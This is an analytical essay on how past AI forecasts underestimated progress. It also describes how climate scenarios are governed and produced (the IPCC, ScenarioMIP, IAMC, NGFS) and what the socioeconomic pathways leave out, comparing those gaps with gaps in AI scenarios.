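Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September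 2026. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed that by July.

The largest forecasting error was on unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

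Todd blames two mistakes for many of his forecasting errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also projected test scores as if they would rise by the same number of points at each step. A score that has just doubled from 2% to 4% will reach 10% after three more steps if it gains two points per step, but 32% if it keeps doubling.

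This is strong evidence against assuming slow progress, but it is weaker than the length of the list suggests. The faster trend caused several of the misses, so they aren't separate failures of judgement. Some forecasters also did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for several tests were close. The forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast was higher than Todd's, which was for a year later. Their one large error was also an underestimate, by 20 percentage points on a cybersecurity test called Cybench.

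*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, though by less than many people expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July raised that to 75%. At 75%, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months in reality. At 65%, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario was too slow on revenue, giving the leading AI company an annualised $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's figure was around $65 billion, according to Todd.

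A fast scenario therefore got the dates wrong but was still a better guide to capabilities than the typical forecast. With RCP8.5, by contrast, the world moved away from the scenario as coal use stopped growing quickly. The two kinds of error also have different consequences. A government that defaults to a fast scenario may write rules for machines that don't exist yet, or spend money on defences too early. One that defaults to a slow scenario may find that the abilities it planned to regulate in 2030 have arrived in 2026, as they did for anyone who relied on Todd's forecast for mathematics.

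### Fast technology and slow institutions

Todd's article also reports that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by now. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer an explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace at which people and organisations change will limit how fast society changes. AI may find promising drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms the way regulators test medicines.

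They also doubt that test scores show how close AI is to doing research by itself. AI has improved rapidly at tasks where a program can check the answer, but they see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This suggests that someone who takes the trend in mathematics as a baseline for every kind of work will overestimate AI, though it doesn't contradict Todd on mathematics itself, where proofs can be checked.

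The label "normal" invites the same confusion as "business as usual". It describes a view of how technology spreads, but it sounds like a claim about what to expect if nothing special happens. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, says in its opening lines that "normal" does not mean unimportant, since electricity and the internet were normal technologies too. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they had to explain that it didn't mean "mundane or predictable" either.

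The record so far fits fast progress in capability and slow change in the economy, so a baseline should give separate assumptions for each. The British set scores capability and adoption separately, but none of its five scenarios combines high capability with low adoption. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that this combination is possible but explains that the scenarios generally assume better AI will lead to wider use. A department that relies on the set will have no scenario for the view that Kapoor and colleagues defend.

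Slow adoption of AI by institutions is less reassuring about accidents than about jobs. A hospital has to reorganise before AI can replace many of its staff, but a model can break into a computer system without any such change. Institutions can also be slow to adopt defences. For the question about a serious incident by 2030, a baseline with slow adoption might lower the risk from AI that runs power grids or payment systems, but raise the risk to hospitals and town councils that haven't yet used AI to find security flaws in their software.

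## Who has made climate scenarios since the IPCC stopped commissioning them

A government office, a think tank and a small team of forecasters wrote the AI scenarios discussed above, each under its own rules. Climate scenarios come from an older system that divides the work among several organisations. Until 2006 the IPCC commissioned the scenarios and assessed the research that used them. Since then researchers have organised the scenario writing themselves, while the IPCC still assesses the research.

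### The 2006 decision

The IPCC began to reconsider its role in 2005, when 91 experts met at Laxenburg in Austria. *Workshop on New Emission Scenarios* (IPCC, 2005) lists the options put to governments before the meeting. The IPCC could assess scenarios that others published, organise a process in which modellers wrote new ones, or write them itself, as it had with IS92 and SRES. Nappo's *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* quotes the main objection to the last option, "a potential conflict of interest". The IPCC would have been assessing its own scenarios, and many of the modellers were also IPCC authors.

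But someone still had to coordinate the work. People at the workshop wanted consistent assumptions, more regional detail, short and long time horizons, and probabilities, but not many scenarios. Modelling teams working separately would probably have settled these conflicts differently, making their results hard to compare.

A task group consulted 85 experts on the question in Seville in March 2006. According to the IPCC's *Recommendations on New Emission Scenarios* (2006), a large majority of them wanted a coordinating body, either the IPCC or one that researchers set up with its help. The task group wanted different people to develop and assess the scenarios, but it would have relaxed that rule if keeping the roles separate threatened the quality of the assessment, presumably because few people outside the modelling teams understood the models well.

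Before governments met in Mauritius in April 2006, the IPCC (2006) circulated a draft decision in which its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, proposed a new task group. The group would have worked out a joint process with researchers and prepared for a special report on the new scenarios.

Governments agreed to much less. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *25th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-25)* (2006) reports that the United States and Australia wanted the IPCC only to assess scenarios. The United States argued that the IPCC's credibility as an assessor mattered most, and that it couldn't keep assessing scenarios separate from developing them if it developed them jointly with climate modellers. Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and most developing countries wanted the IPCC to coordinate their development, so that the scenarios would be comparable and experts from poorer countries would take part. China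 and Peru doubted that these experts' participation could be guaranteed.

Delegates argued over whether the IPCC "may facilitate" or "may coordinate" the work, and settled on "may catalyze". They replaced Pachauri's task group with a single meeting in 2007 and agreed to fund 50 trips to it for experts from developing countries and former communist economies.

### The 2010 design

The American argument was sound, but the organisations separated by the decision still had many people in common. After persuading Pachauri that they could manage the process, modellers founded the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC) to coordinate the new scenarios. According to *Scenarios*, two of the IAMC's three founders had been SRES authors, and most leaders of modelling groups have also been IPCC authors. For a few years the researchers involved met almost every other month, at IPCC-sponsored meetings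 or as part of projects funded by the European Union.

In 2010, Richard Moss and colleagues published the resulting design, the parallel process used to develop the RCPs and SSPs. They wanted scenarios that would serve more purposes, especially studying policy and climate impacts.

The idea of working in parallel was older than their paper. In March 2006 the task group had recommended that climate modellers start from a few benchmark emissions paths in existing research while other teams wrote new scenarios. John Mitchell of the British Met Office suggested using no more than two or three paths. The 2007 meeting planned for four. The IPCC's report on the meeting called the plan a "work in progress" that would need more money from governments and funding agencies.

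SRES was published as a single 600-page report. The new framework is spread across workshop reports, journal articles and special issues, so an outsider has to search through all of them to find out who decided something and why.

### Who does what now

| Body | Part in the work |
|---|---|
| World Climate Research Programme | Oversees CMIP, the project that compares climate models |
| ScenarioMIP | Designs the few scenarios that climate modelling groups run in common |
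| IAMC | Organises the teams that produce the emissions figures, checks their results and helps choose the markers |
| International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) | Hosts the main scenario databases and, since 2024, the IAMC's secretariat |
| Climate modelling groups | Run the scenarios through Earth system models |
| IPCC authors | Assess the published research and decide which submitted scenarios to use |

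Nobody is in charge of the whole process of making climate scenarios. The World Climate Research Programme has three sponsors: the World Meteorological Organization, UNESCO's oceanographic commission, and the International Science Council, a non-governmental association made up mostly of science academies and research councils. ScenarioMIP has a steering committee of 21 scientists under three co-chairs, Brian O'Neill, Claudia Tebaldi and Detlef van Vuuren.

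The IPCC calls itself "neutral with regards to the assumptions underlying the scenarios" it assesses. This neutrality follows from the 2006 decision, but few readers of an IPCC graph will know that the IPCC neither wrote the scenarios nor vouches for their assumptions. Many journalists didn't know it in May 2026, when they reported that the IPCC had scrapped RCP8.5.

### How ScenarioMIP made the 2026 set

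Van Vuuren and colleagues give the main dates for the newest scenarios.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20–22 June 2023 | ScenarioMIP holds its first meeting on the new set, in Reading in England |
| September 2023 | Two webinars present the first ideas to researchers |
| Late 2023 | An advisory group of about 80 people reviews a draft |
| May 2024 | Scientists and other users comment in an open review |
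| September 2024 | Integrated assessment teams start producing emissions and land-use figures |
| 7 April 2026 | The design paper appears, with the figures nearly finished |

The design took 15 months before any team started modelling. The journal that published the paper also opened it to public comment, so reviewers had three chances to object.

ScenarioMIP described the seven scenarios mostly in words and asked modelling teams for several numerical versions of each. An IAMC working group checked the results and organised the choice of one version of each scenario as its marker. ScenarioMIP then discussed the markers with representatives of CMIP and of likely users.

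ScenarioMIP preferred a version built on SSP3 as the marker for the High scenario, even though versions built on SSP5 often had slightly higher emissions. One reason was that people in SSP3 would find it harder to adapt, which makes the scenario more interesting to impact researchers. The choice is reasonable because the difference in emissions was small, but it means the High marker is not necessarily the upper limit of what the modellers found plausible.

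### The delay between scenarios and climate runs

CMIP's sixth round, which lasted from 2015 to 2020, was delayed partly because ScenarioMIP chose scenarios built on the SSPs. Unlike the RCPs, these scenarios needed new emissions figures before climate modellers could start. Most impact studies available for the IPCC's sixth assessment used climate runs from the fifth round or earlier.

The new round was supposed to be faster. Van Vuuren and colleagues planned for the first climate simulations to start in spring 2026 and take about three months, but in September Hausfather reported that modelling groups had only just begun. Studies need to appear in 2026 or 2027 to be useful to the IPCC's seventh assessment. Van Vuuren and colleagues had described the time for impact research as "quite constrained" even on the original schedule, so the IPCC's next volume on impacts may again rely largely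 on older climate runs.

The IPCC can do little about this because it doesn't commission the model runs. Its member governments set the date of the assessment, but the modelling groups depend on their own budgets and computers.

Emulators could shorten the wait. These are fast statistical or machine-learning programs that imitate an Earth system model's output, including its regional detail. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect them to replace some of the large runs before long, but chose not to rely on them for the 2026 set. Emulators are still weak at reproducing daily weather and combinations of variables, such as heat and drought together. There are also few examples to train them on for scenarios in which the planet warms and then cools, as it does in several of the new ones.

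### The open call for scenarios

The IPCC's volume on cutting emissions draws on the seven ScenarioMIP scenarios and also on a database of other scenarios that modelling teams submit. For the sixth assessment, teams submitted more than 2,000 global scenarios. Nearly 1,700 passed the checks, which required a scenario to report certain basic quantities and roughly match the historical record.

For the seventh assessment, teams submit to the Scenario Compass Initiative, a database that stays open between assessments. The IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* invites any modelling team to take part. Each scenario must come from a formal quantitative model and run to at least 2040, preferably 2100. The call particularly encourages scenarios about overshoot, justice, and societies other than the middle-of-the-road one that dominated the last database.

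Teams had to submit their scenarios by 29 September 2026 to be considered for the first draft of the IPCC report. Later scenarios remain eligible if they are published before the IPCC's cut-off date. Submission doesn't guarantee inclusion, because IPCC authors decide what to use.

A permanent database spreads out the work of checking scenarios, which used to pile up during the assessment. It also lets other researchers see the data earlier than they could for the sixth assessment, when IPCC authors released the full database only when they had finished. Under the new system, teams can still keep unpublished scenarios private until a journal accepts the accompanying paper.

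### Why the submissions are not a sample

Research teams submit the climate scenarios they have, which they usually made because a funder or a journal was interested in a particular question. The scenarios are therefore not a random sample of possible futures, and their average doesn't represent those futures the way the average answer in a random poll represents all voters.

The IPCC's database sets no limit on how many scenarios one model can contribute, so a single model can skew the median. About two dozen models supplied the global scenarios that passed the checks for the sixth assessment, and some supplied far more than others. Suppose ten models produce scenarios that limit warming to the same level. Nine of them contribute five scenarios each, all reaching net-zero emissions in 2070, and the tenth contributes 100 scenarios that reach it in 2050. The median net-zero year is then 2050,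 although it is 2070 in nine of the ten models.

Counting each model once wouldn't solve the problem. Nappo points out that modellers didn't develop their models independently, so ten models that agree may share the same mistake. Nappo concludes that neither the average scenario in the database nor the range containing the middle half of the scenarios has any meaning as a probability.

This also weakens Hausfather, Peters and Forster's estimate of climate progress, which started from the average no-policy scenario in this database. A different mix of submissions would have given a different average.

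The database can still support some conclusions. The IPCC reported that emissions peak before 2025 in modelled pathways that limit warming to 1.5 °C. Nappo defends this finding because many teams, including some that studied delayed action, reached the same result in different ways. Their agreement is evidence about what the target requires, though it doesn't show how likely the world is to meet it.

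In *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026) propose giving more weight to scenarios that are relevant to the question, meet quality standards and differ from the others. When they tried this on the IPCC's database, the most heavily represented models lost some influence and the dates for net zero changed.

IPCC authors have made similar corrections case by case. When calculating emissions statistics for their 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, they left out 13 nearly identical scenarios from one group. Formal weights make such decisions visible, but someone still has to decide what counts as relevant or good, and weighting does not make the set a random sample.

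### A few institutions

Pielke complains in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee* (2026) that the same small group keeps making the scenarios. He counted 64 people who wrote the design paper for the 2026 set or created the accompanying dataset. Of these, 21 had co-authored at least one of the main papers behind the RCPs or SSPs. Sixteen of the dataset's 29 creators work at IIASA or the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. Of the 36 institutions involved, 15 are in Europe, six in the United States, two in India, two in Africa and one in China.

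The first count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two-thirds of the group had not written any of those earlier papers. Some continuity is also useful, since people who worked on an earlier set know what went wrong with it. IIASA and Potsdam's share of the dataset is more striking. Part of it may reflect IIASA's processing of data for everyone, but a group this concentrated can also share assumptions that none of its members thinks to question. The return to coal in RCP8.5 was such an assumption, and Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, who challenged it, were not on any of the teams that built the RCPs.

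Pielke objects that ScenarioMIP has no public charter, no published procedure for choosing its members and no standard declarations of interest, though he alleges no wrongdoing. The European Food Safety Authority makes its experts declare their financial interests every year and excludes those with active commercial ties to the industries concerned. CMIP's own leaders wrote in March 2025 that the project needed "more consistent and granular governance and guidance".

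He is wrong, however, that the public had no chance to comment. ScenarioMIP held an open review in 2024, and the journal held another. Van Vuuren and colleagues had already responded to complaints about inclusiveness by enlarging the steering committee and creating the advisory group. These steps let more people comment on the scenarios, but they don't show how ScenarioMIP chooses the people who make the final decisions.

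### A proposal for open comparisons

Modellers at the centre of the system have also called for change. Fujimori, Krey and colleagues (2025) set out a plan for opening it up in *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios*. The 14 authors include van Vuuren and three researchers affiliated with IIASA. By their count, 937 of the 1,336 scenarios in the IPCC's sixth assessment, or 70%, came from projects in which several teams ran their models under the same instructions.

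The organisers of a comparison project choose its question and often its participants. The United States coordinated six of the seven major comparisons that Fujimori and colleagues list from before 2010. Europe coordinated nine of the 16 from 2010 to 2021, including the three most recent. In EU-funded projects, a team usually had to belong to the project's consortium to take part. A capable team in Brazil or China that wasn't a partner could publish its own scenarios but had no say in what the large comparisons studied.

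Under the proposal, anyone could suggest a comparison to a central body, perhaps the IAMC, which would endorse the useful ones. The organisers would publish their instructions for comment before any modelling began, and every team with a suitable model could join. The database would then compare each submission with historical statistics and near-term limits, such as the number of nuclear plants under construction, and check its arithmetic, such as whether the parts add up to the total. Finally, the organisers would publish a paper and release the data.

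The Scenario Compass call lets outsiders submit scenarios to an open database. An open comparison would go further by also letting them help choose the questions the scenarios address.

Fujimori and colleagues acknowledge that the process would be slower and need more staff, especially to check data from inexperienced teams. In IIASA's *Democratizing global climate modeling*, Fujimori accepts "sacrificing efficiency to a certain extent". Funding is a harder problem, because governments support the World Climate Research Programme, which oversees the comparison of climate models, but the IAMC has no such backing. Teams in countries without a modelling tradition would also need years of training before they could make much use of an invitation.

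Private donors cover some of the costs. The Bezos Earth Fund, for example, supported the study through the Scenario Compass Initiative. Fujimori and colleagues want a wider mix of funders to avoid favouring particular countries. This would also make it harder for one donor to influence which scenarios get made, much as having many member governments helped the IEA resist American pressure over Net Zero.

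### Central banks and a retracted study

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of about 145 central banks and financial supervisors, relies on the same modelling teams. It publishes scenarios that supervisors use to test whether banks could withstand climate damage or a sudden change in climate policy. Three integrated assessment models, one each from IIASA, Potsdam and an American laboratory, supply the emissions and energy figures. IIASA hosts the database, and the ClimateWorks Foundation, which funds efforts to cut emissions, helped pay for the 2024 edition.

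In that edition, the NGFS (2024) adopted a new damage function, a formula that converts warming into lost economic output. It based the formula on a 2024 *Nature* study by Kotz and colleagues. The estimated loss in 2050 under current policies, relative to a world without climate change, rose from about 5% of world output to about 15%. Different temperatures accounted for only 1.5 percentage points of the increase, and the new formula accounted for most of the rest.

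*Nature* later retracted the study. The retraction removes the main support for an estimate that had roughly tripled in a single update, but it doesn't show that the old figure of 5% was right. A supervisor whose test made loan losses proportional to lost output would have roughly tripled its projected losses after that update. The retraction doesn't affect the emissions paths, which come from the three models.

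The NGFS had warned users in 2024 that its damage estimates were highly uncertain, and said it would review its scenarios for an update in 2026. Pielke wrote in spring 2026 that the NGFS had been the retracted study's main funder and was still using its results. If he is right on both points, the network kept research it had paid for in a common standard after the journal had withdrawn it.

The network let users compare three models of the energy system but based its new damage formula on one study. Banks in Brazil and Japan that used the new estimates would therefore have made the same error, and comparing their results wouldn't have revealed it. Supervisors could reduce this risk by running each test with at least two damage formulas from unrelated research teams. They would lose the convenience of a single number, but if the results differed widely, they would have reason not to set a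 bank's capital based on any one of them.

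## What the socioeconomic pathways leave out

Central banks needed a separate damage formula because the SSPs assume that climate change does no harm to the economy. Their growth figures also leave out wars and financial crises. The pathways have no rule for sharing the cost of emissions cuts between countries, and they barely mention digital technology. Some of these omissions were deliberate, and how much each one matters depends on how the pathways are used.

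### Politics and war

SSP3, the divided world, is supposed to be one of the two most pessimistic pathways. Its storyline includes weak institutions and rivalry between regions, but the income figures that go with it show little sign of either. *On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Buhaug and Vestby, 2019) examines 12 countries with incomes below $1,000 per person in 2013, including Burundi, Mali and Zimbabwe. In the OECD's version of SSP3, these countries grow by an average of 3.2% a year until 2100, compared with 0.1% a year between 1970 and 2013. From 2013 to 2100, an income of $800 would rise to about $12,000 at the faster rate and about $870 at the slower one.

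The optimism comes from the growth model. Teams at the OECD, IIASA and the Potsdam Institute each projected growth for all five SSPs, using a model in which poor countries catch up as their people become better educated, because copying technology is cheaper than inventing it. The poorest countries catch up strongly with the richest in 14 of the 15 projections. The exception is IIASA's version of SSP3, which holds school enrolment rates at their 2010 level. Buhaug and Vestby think this projection is the closest to past trends and is better described as "business as usual" than "most pessimistic".

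None of the projections includes sudden setbacks. Suppose a country grows by 4% a year for eight years and then loses a fifth of its output in a two-year war. After ten years it is 9% richer, but it would have been 48% richer if growth had continued. Buhaug and Vestby show that output has fallen more often in countries that fight wars or depend on exporting raw materials. Poverty in turn makes civil war more likely. Yet in almost all the projections, the countries that have had the most setbacks grow fastest.

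The figure of 0.1% exaggerates the problem, because Buhaug and Vestby chose the 12 countries for being poor in 2013, which excludes countries that were poor in 1970 and then grew quickly. Their other comparison avoids this by sorting countries by income in 1970. On average, the poor countries in it grew about as fast as the rich ones. That is much better than 0.1%, but it gives little support for assuming that poor countries will catch up.

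The modellers acknowledged that they had left out war and bad government. Dellink, in *Long-term economic growth and environmental pressure*, calls such projections "trend pathways". A trend doesn't have to show when a war breaks out, but projected incomes will be too high unless it includes the average economic loss from wars. The error hardly affects projected global emissions, since the poorest countries emit very little. It matters much more in a study of how many people a drought would kill, because the projected incomes make people look better protected than they are likely to be.

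Researchers have since added projections of governance, extreme poverty and the risk of armed conflict to the SSPs. They usually find a statistical relationship in past data, such as the one between income and civil war, and apply it to the incomes in each pathway. Because those incomes rise too smoothly, the projected futures are too peaceful. Buhaug and Vestby raise this problem with several studies, including a forecast of civil conflict that Buhaug had co-written. The added projections also leave the growth figures unchanged, so a war predicted for 2040 doesn't lower incomes in 2041. A full fix would require calculating growth and conflict together, which some researchers had begun to attempt by 2019.

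The growth figures still look optimistic. *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures* (Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues, 2026) reports that even in SSP2, the middle pathway, income inequality falls about twice as fast as it has in recent years.

### Incomes and emissions cuts in the Global South

Other critics think the scenarios are too unequal. *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman, 2024) examines 556 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 or 2 °C. In all of them, regions still differ widely in income, energy use and emissions in 2050.

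*Climate Justice and Equitable Futures* (Kanitkar and Jayaraman, 2025) reports that in the 1.5 °C scenarios, income per person rises on average from $3,000 in 2020 to $9,000 in 2050 in Sub-Saharan Africa, and from $55,000 to $72,000 in North America. In an earlier briefing, Jayaraman, Kanitkar and Mythri (2023) found that the average North American would use six to eight times as much energy in 2050 as the average person in Sub-Saharan Africa, and about five times as much as the average South Asian. The energy figures include renewables, so limits on fossil fuels alone don't explain the gap.

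The same income figures also support Buhaug and Vestby's complaint. North American incomes fall from about 18 times African ones to eight times, which is rapid catching up by historical standards, although the gap in dollars widens from $52,000 to $63,000. The two criticisms are compatible, since Buhaug and Vestby ask what is likely to happen to poor countries, while Kanitkar and her co-authors ask what would be fair to them. A relief agency planning for droughts needs a scenario in which African incomes stagnate, while a climate negotiator may need one in which they converge with European incomes. The SSPs include few scenarios of stagnation and none in which incomes converge that far.

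Most of the models calculate the cheapest way to cut emissions enough to meet a global limit. If cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $20 in India and $60 in Germany, the cuts come first in India. The models also put most of the removal of carbon dioxide in developing countries. Jayaraman and colleagues calculate that in the strictest scenarios, these countries account for 65% to 85% of the carbon dioxide captured or absorbed before the world reaches net zero. In the two models that supplied the most scenarios, Sub-Saharan Africa cuts its emissions faster than any other region during the 2020s.

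Modellers answer that a least-cost scenario shows where cuts are cheapest and leaves open who should pay. Germany could pay for cuts in India, and both countries would be better off than if Germany made more expensive cuts at home. The economics is sound, but Pachauri and colleagues cite estimates of the payments needed that range from a few hundred billion dollars to trillions, and they acknowledge that governments would fight over them. IIASA's *Fair climate* (2022) concedes that the least-cost approach "assigns most of the effort to developing nations", which have the least money for it and the least responsibility for past emissions.

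Readers also tend to forget the condition. The IPCC warned in its summary that most of the scenarios make no explicit assumptions about global equity. It also reported that greenhouse gas emissions fall by 43% by 2030 in the 1.5 °C scenarios. Later that year, governments at the COP27 climate talks stated in their decision that the 1.5 °C limit "requires" the 43% cut. Kanitkar and Jayaraman object that this turned a projection into an instruction and dropped the warning about who would bear the burden. African Arguments' *Modelling injustice* reports that participants at a meeting of experts who support African climate negotiators raised similar concerns about equity.

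The answer about payments doesn't cover the income gap, most of which comes from the growth projections that modellers use before they impose any climate policy. Loosening the limit from 1.5 °C to 2 °C barely changes average incomes in 2050, which are $9,000 for Sub-Saharan Africa and $72,000 for North America in both scenarios.

Kanitkar and Jayaraman built alternative scenarios that keep the world's total emissions between 2020 and 2050 almost unchanged but have rich countries cut faster. In one set, every country's energy use converges on 75 gigajoules per person by 2050, and each country gets a share of the remaining emissions based on fairness. Germany would then have to reach net zero by 2039, six years before its official target, for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.7 °C. These scenarios show that a fairer division is compatible with the same climate goal, but not whether Germany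 could replace its power stations, boilers and cars in time, which is the kind of question the larger models are designed for.

Users can also account for fairness themselves. When the European Union's scientific advisers recommended an emissions target for 2040, they considered Europe's high past emissions as well as what was feasible in the models. They chose a cut of 90% to 95% from 1990 levels, stricter than the median of the scenarios they had consulted.

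The location of the modelling teams may help explain why so few scenarios started from fairness. European models produced about 82% of the 556 scenarios. The only model from a developing country was Brazilian and produced 6%. The IPCC's entry rules may also have kept out some alternatives, because a scenario had to come from a formal model and run to 2100. The current call for submissions relaxes only the 2100 requirement.

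### Climate damage

In most integrated assessment models, economic growth is an input, so a drought may reduce the wheat harvest but can't make the whole economy smaller. Tebaldi, O'Neill and Byers (2026), in *Climate Impacts in Scenarios*, argue that leaving out the effect of climate damage on growth could make the scenarios too extreme at both ends. Tebaldi and O'Neill help choose the scenarios as two of ScenarioMIP's three co-chairs.

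Severe warming could slow economic growth and so reduce emissions, in which case the highest scenarios would be too high. The lowest scenarios depend on forests and other vegetation to remove carbon dioxide. Models usually include the extra growth that plants get from more carbon dioxide in the air, but rarely the droughts and fires that kill them, so these scenarios may be too low.

As a rough calculation, suppose climate damage grows steadily from nothing today to 20% of world output in 2100, and emissions fall in proportion. Total emissions to 2100 in the High scenario of the 2026 set would fall by about 10%, or 340 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The IPCC estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, so the damage would reduce the scenario's warming of 3.3 °C by about 0.15 °C. The Low-to-Negative scenario removes 2,360 billion tonnes. If drought, fire and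 other failures prevented a fifth of that, the planet would end up about 0.2 °C warmer. Leaving out these failures matters more than leaving out the damage to output, because 0.2 °C can decide whether a scenario returns to 1.5 °C.

Climate damage could even raise emissions at the high end. When rivers run low, countries may burn gas to replace hydropower, and hotter summers increase the demand for air conditioning. A government that has to rebuild flooded towns may also postpone spending on clean energy. Tebaldi and colleagues report that models with a damage formula produce significantly different emissions, but few teams have tested this, and estimates of the damage vary widely.

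The models are also badly suited to representing disasters. Some optimize over the whole century with perfect knowledge of the future, so they can include a dam suited to the climate of 2060 but not an unexpected flood. Others are solved one time step at a time, which allows for unexpected floods but leaves out preparation for foreseeable changes. In both kinds, a step usually covers one to ten years and a region may cover most of a continent, while a flood lasts days and hits one valley.

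Tebaldi and colleagues propose that modelling teams run a common experiment. Each team would take its existing scenario, calculate the warming, apply a shared damage formula to the economy and see how much emissions change. If the change were large, the teams would repeat the experiment with the economy and the climate affecting each other at every step. Later experiments would replace the single formula with separate effects on crops, water, workers and energy demand. The teams would also test low and high estimates of damage as well as a central one, which is necessary, as the central banks found when *Nature* retracted the one study behind their formula.

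The new scenarios would supplement the old ones, which impact studies still need for comparison. But scenarios that leave out climate damage are a poor basis for judging which emissions are plausible.

People also react to damage politically. *From fAIrplay to climate wars* (Pereira, Morrow and colleagues, 2021) describes a five-day workshop in Maryland where 19 participants, including three science fiction writers, wrote climate futures that branched at important decisions. The organiser introduced cards with surprise events at unpredictable moments. The stories suggested four influences that the usual scenarios omit: the motivation to cut emissions, the temptation to rely on a technical fix, social unrest and trust in institutions. Modellers can test these influences, though a workshop can't measure how strong they are.

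### Digital technology and AI

The SSP storylines cover technology mainly through how quickly clean power improves and how easily it spreads. *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Fan, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the storylines mention digital technology only once, in SSP5. Henrik Carlsen and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI could affect every driver of the SSPs and quickly make today's scenarios obsolete, according to a summary by the Stockholm Environment Institute.

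The omission was reasonable when O'Neill and colleagues wrote the storylines, because they wanted to know what makes emissions hard to cut, and energy technology affects emissions more directly than computers do. SSP5 also describes a very rich, technically advanced world. But in all the SSPs, poor countries get richer through education, and the SSPs were not designed to distinguish between two ways AI could change that. If AI could do much of the work that educated people do now, a country might send every child to school and still fail to catch up. Cheap AI tutors and doctors might instead help it catch up sooner.

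Fan and colleagues added a measure of digital transformation to each pathway. They used a United Nations index of internet access, skills and online public services in 62 countries between 2003 and 2020. They found that a country's score depended on its income, research spending and population, and used the SSPs' projections of these to estimate future scores. In SSP3, 45% of the people in the sample live in countries with low or very low scores in 2050, compared with 5% in SSP5. In SSP2, Sub-Saharan Africa doesn't pass North America's 2020 score until 2085, and even that may be too optimistic because the African countries in the sample are richer than average. A rougher estimate for 180 countries puts 35% of the world's people, about 3.5 billion, in the lower categories under SSP3.

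These projections are useful for studying who will have access to digital services, but they don't resolve Carlsen's criticism. The calculation includes the effect of income on digital technology but not the reverse, so AI can't speed up growth or put anyone out of work. The data also end in 2020, before chatbots became widely used. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that generative AI could break the patterns they rely on.

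The economic effect could be large. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study forecast that the American economy would grow 3.5% a year under rapid AI progress. At that rate, it would be 5.6 times its starting size after 50 years, compared with 2.3 times at the usual forecast of 1.7%. Emissions would depend on how people powered the larger economy.

### The same gaps in AI scenarios

AI scenarios deal with politics better than the SSPs do, since they include rivalry between governments, export controls and international agreements. But they cover much less of the world. The main actors in *AI 2027* are the United States and China, while other countries mostly look on and demand a pause. The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios concentrate on American companies and on the governments of the United States, China and the European Union. The British government's set is about Britain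 and its allies, and the survey by Karger and colleagues is about the American economy.

Scenarios about who builds the most advanced AI can reasonably focus on the United States and China, because most of the world's new AI computing capacity goes to those two countries. But about four-fifths of the world's people live elsewhere, and scenarios should include them when they describe how AI affects people.

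The existing sets, for example, include very little about how losing jobs to AI could affect the Philippines, where call centres for foreign companies are a major industry. In Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario, AI surpasses human customer service agents, and the economists estimate how rapid progress would affect employment in America. The Philippines could lose a larger share of its income than America and would have less money to support the people who lost their jobs. Its government also couldn't tax the American companies that gained the business as easily as Washington could.

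The people consulted were also mostly specialists. The *AI 2027* team received comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI and its governance, and ran about 25 tabletop exercises. Karger and colleagues also included the general public, but respondents could only make forecasts about the scenarios and questions they were shown, so they could not add an effect that the researchers had overlooked.

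AI scenarios also treat feedback unevenly. Epoch AI's GATE model includes a loop that speeds up progress, in which extra output pays for more AI, but it omits accidents, which could slow progress by frightening investors or leading governments to restrict AI. As with the high climate scenarios, its fastest runs may therefore be too fast.

### New authors or new models

Pachauri and colleagues, most of whom work at well-funded institutions in rich countries, group possible reforms of climate scenarios into three types. Modellers could refine existing models, for example by publishing their assumptions about fairness. They could redesign scenarios around a fair division of effort or a decent standard of living for everyone. They could also give people from underrepresented regions a real part in deciding what to model, which would require steady funding and pay for contributors.

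In *Solving science conundrums in the climate-nature-equity polycrisis with integrated transformative scenarios*, Pereira, Gibson and colleagues (2026) argue that incremental additions to existing frameworks are unlikely to capture the changes needed to stop biodiversity loss, because the models reproduce today's institutions. They listed 197 models used to study the future. Almost half are climate models, integrated assessment models or models of the whole economy, and only four simulate individual people or firms that respond to one another. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that most researchers use a few kinds of model. Pereira and colleagues want several complementary approaches and reject a single "model of everything".

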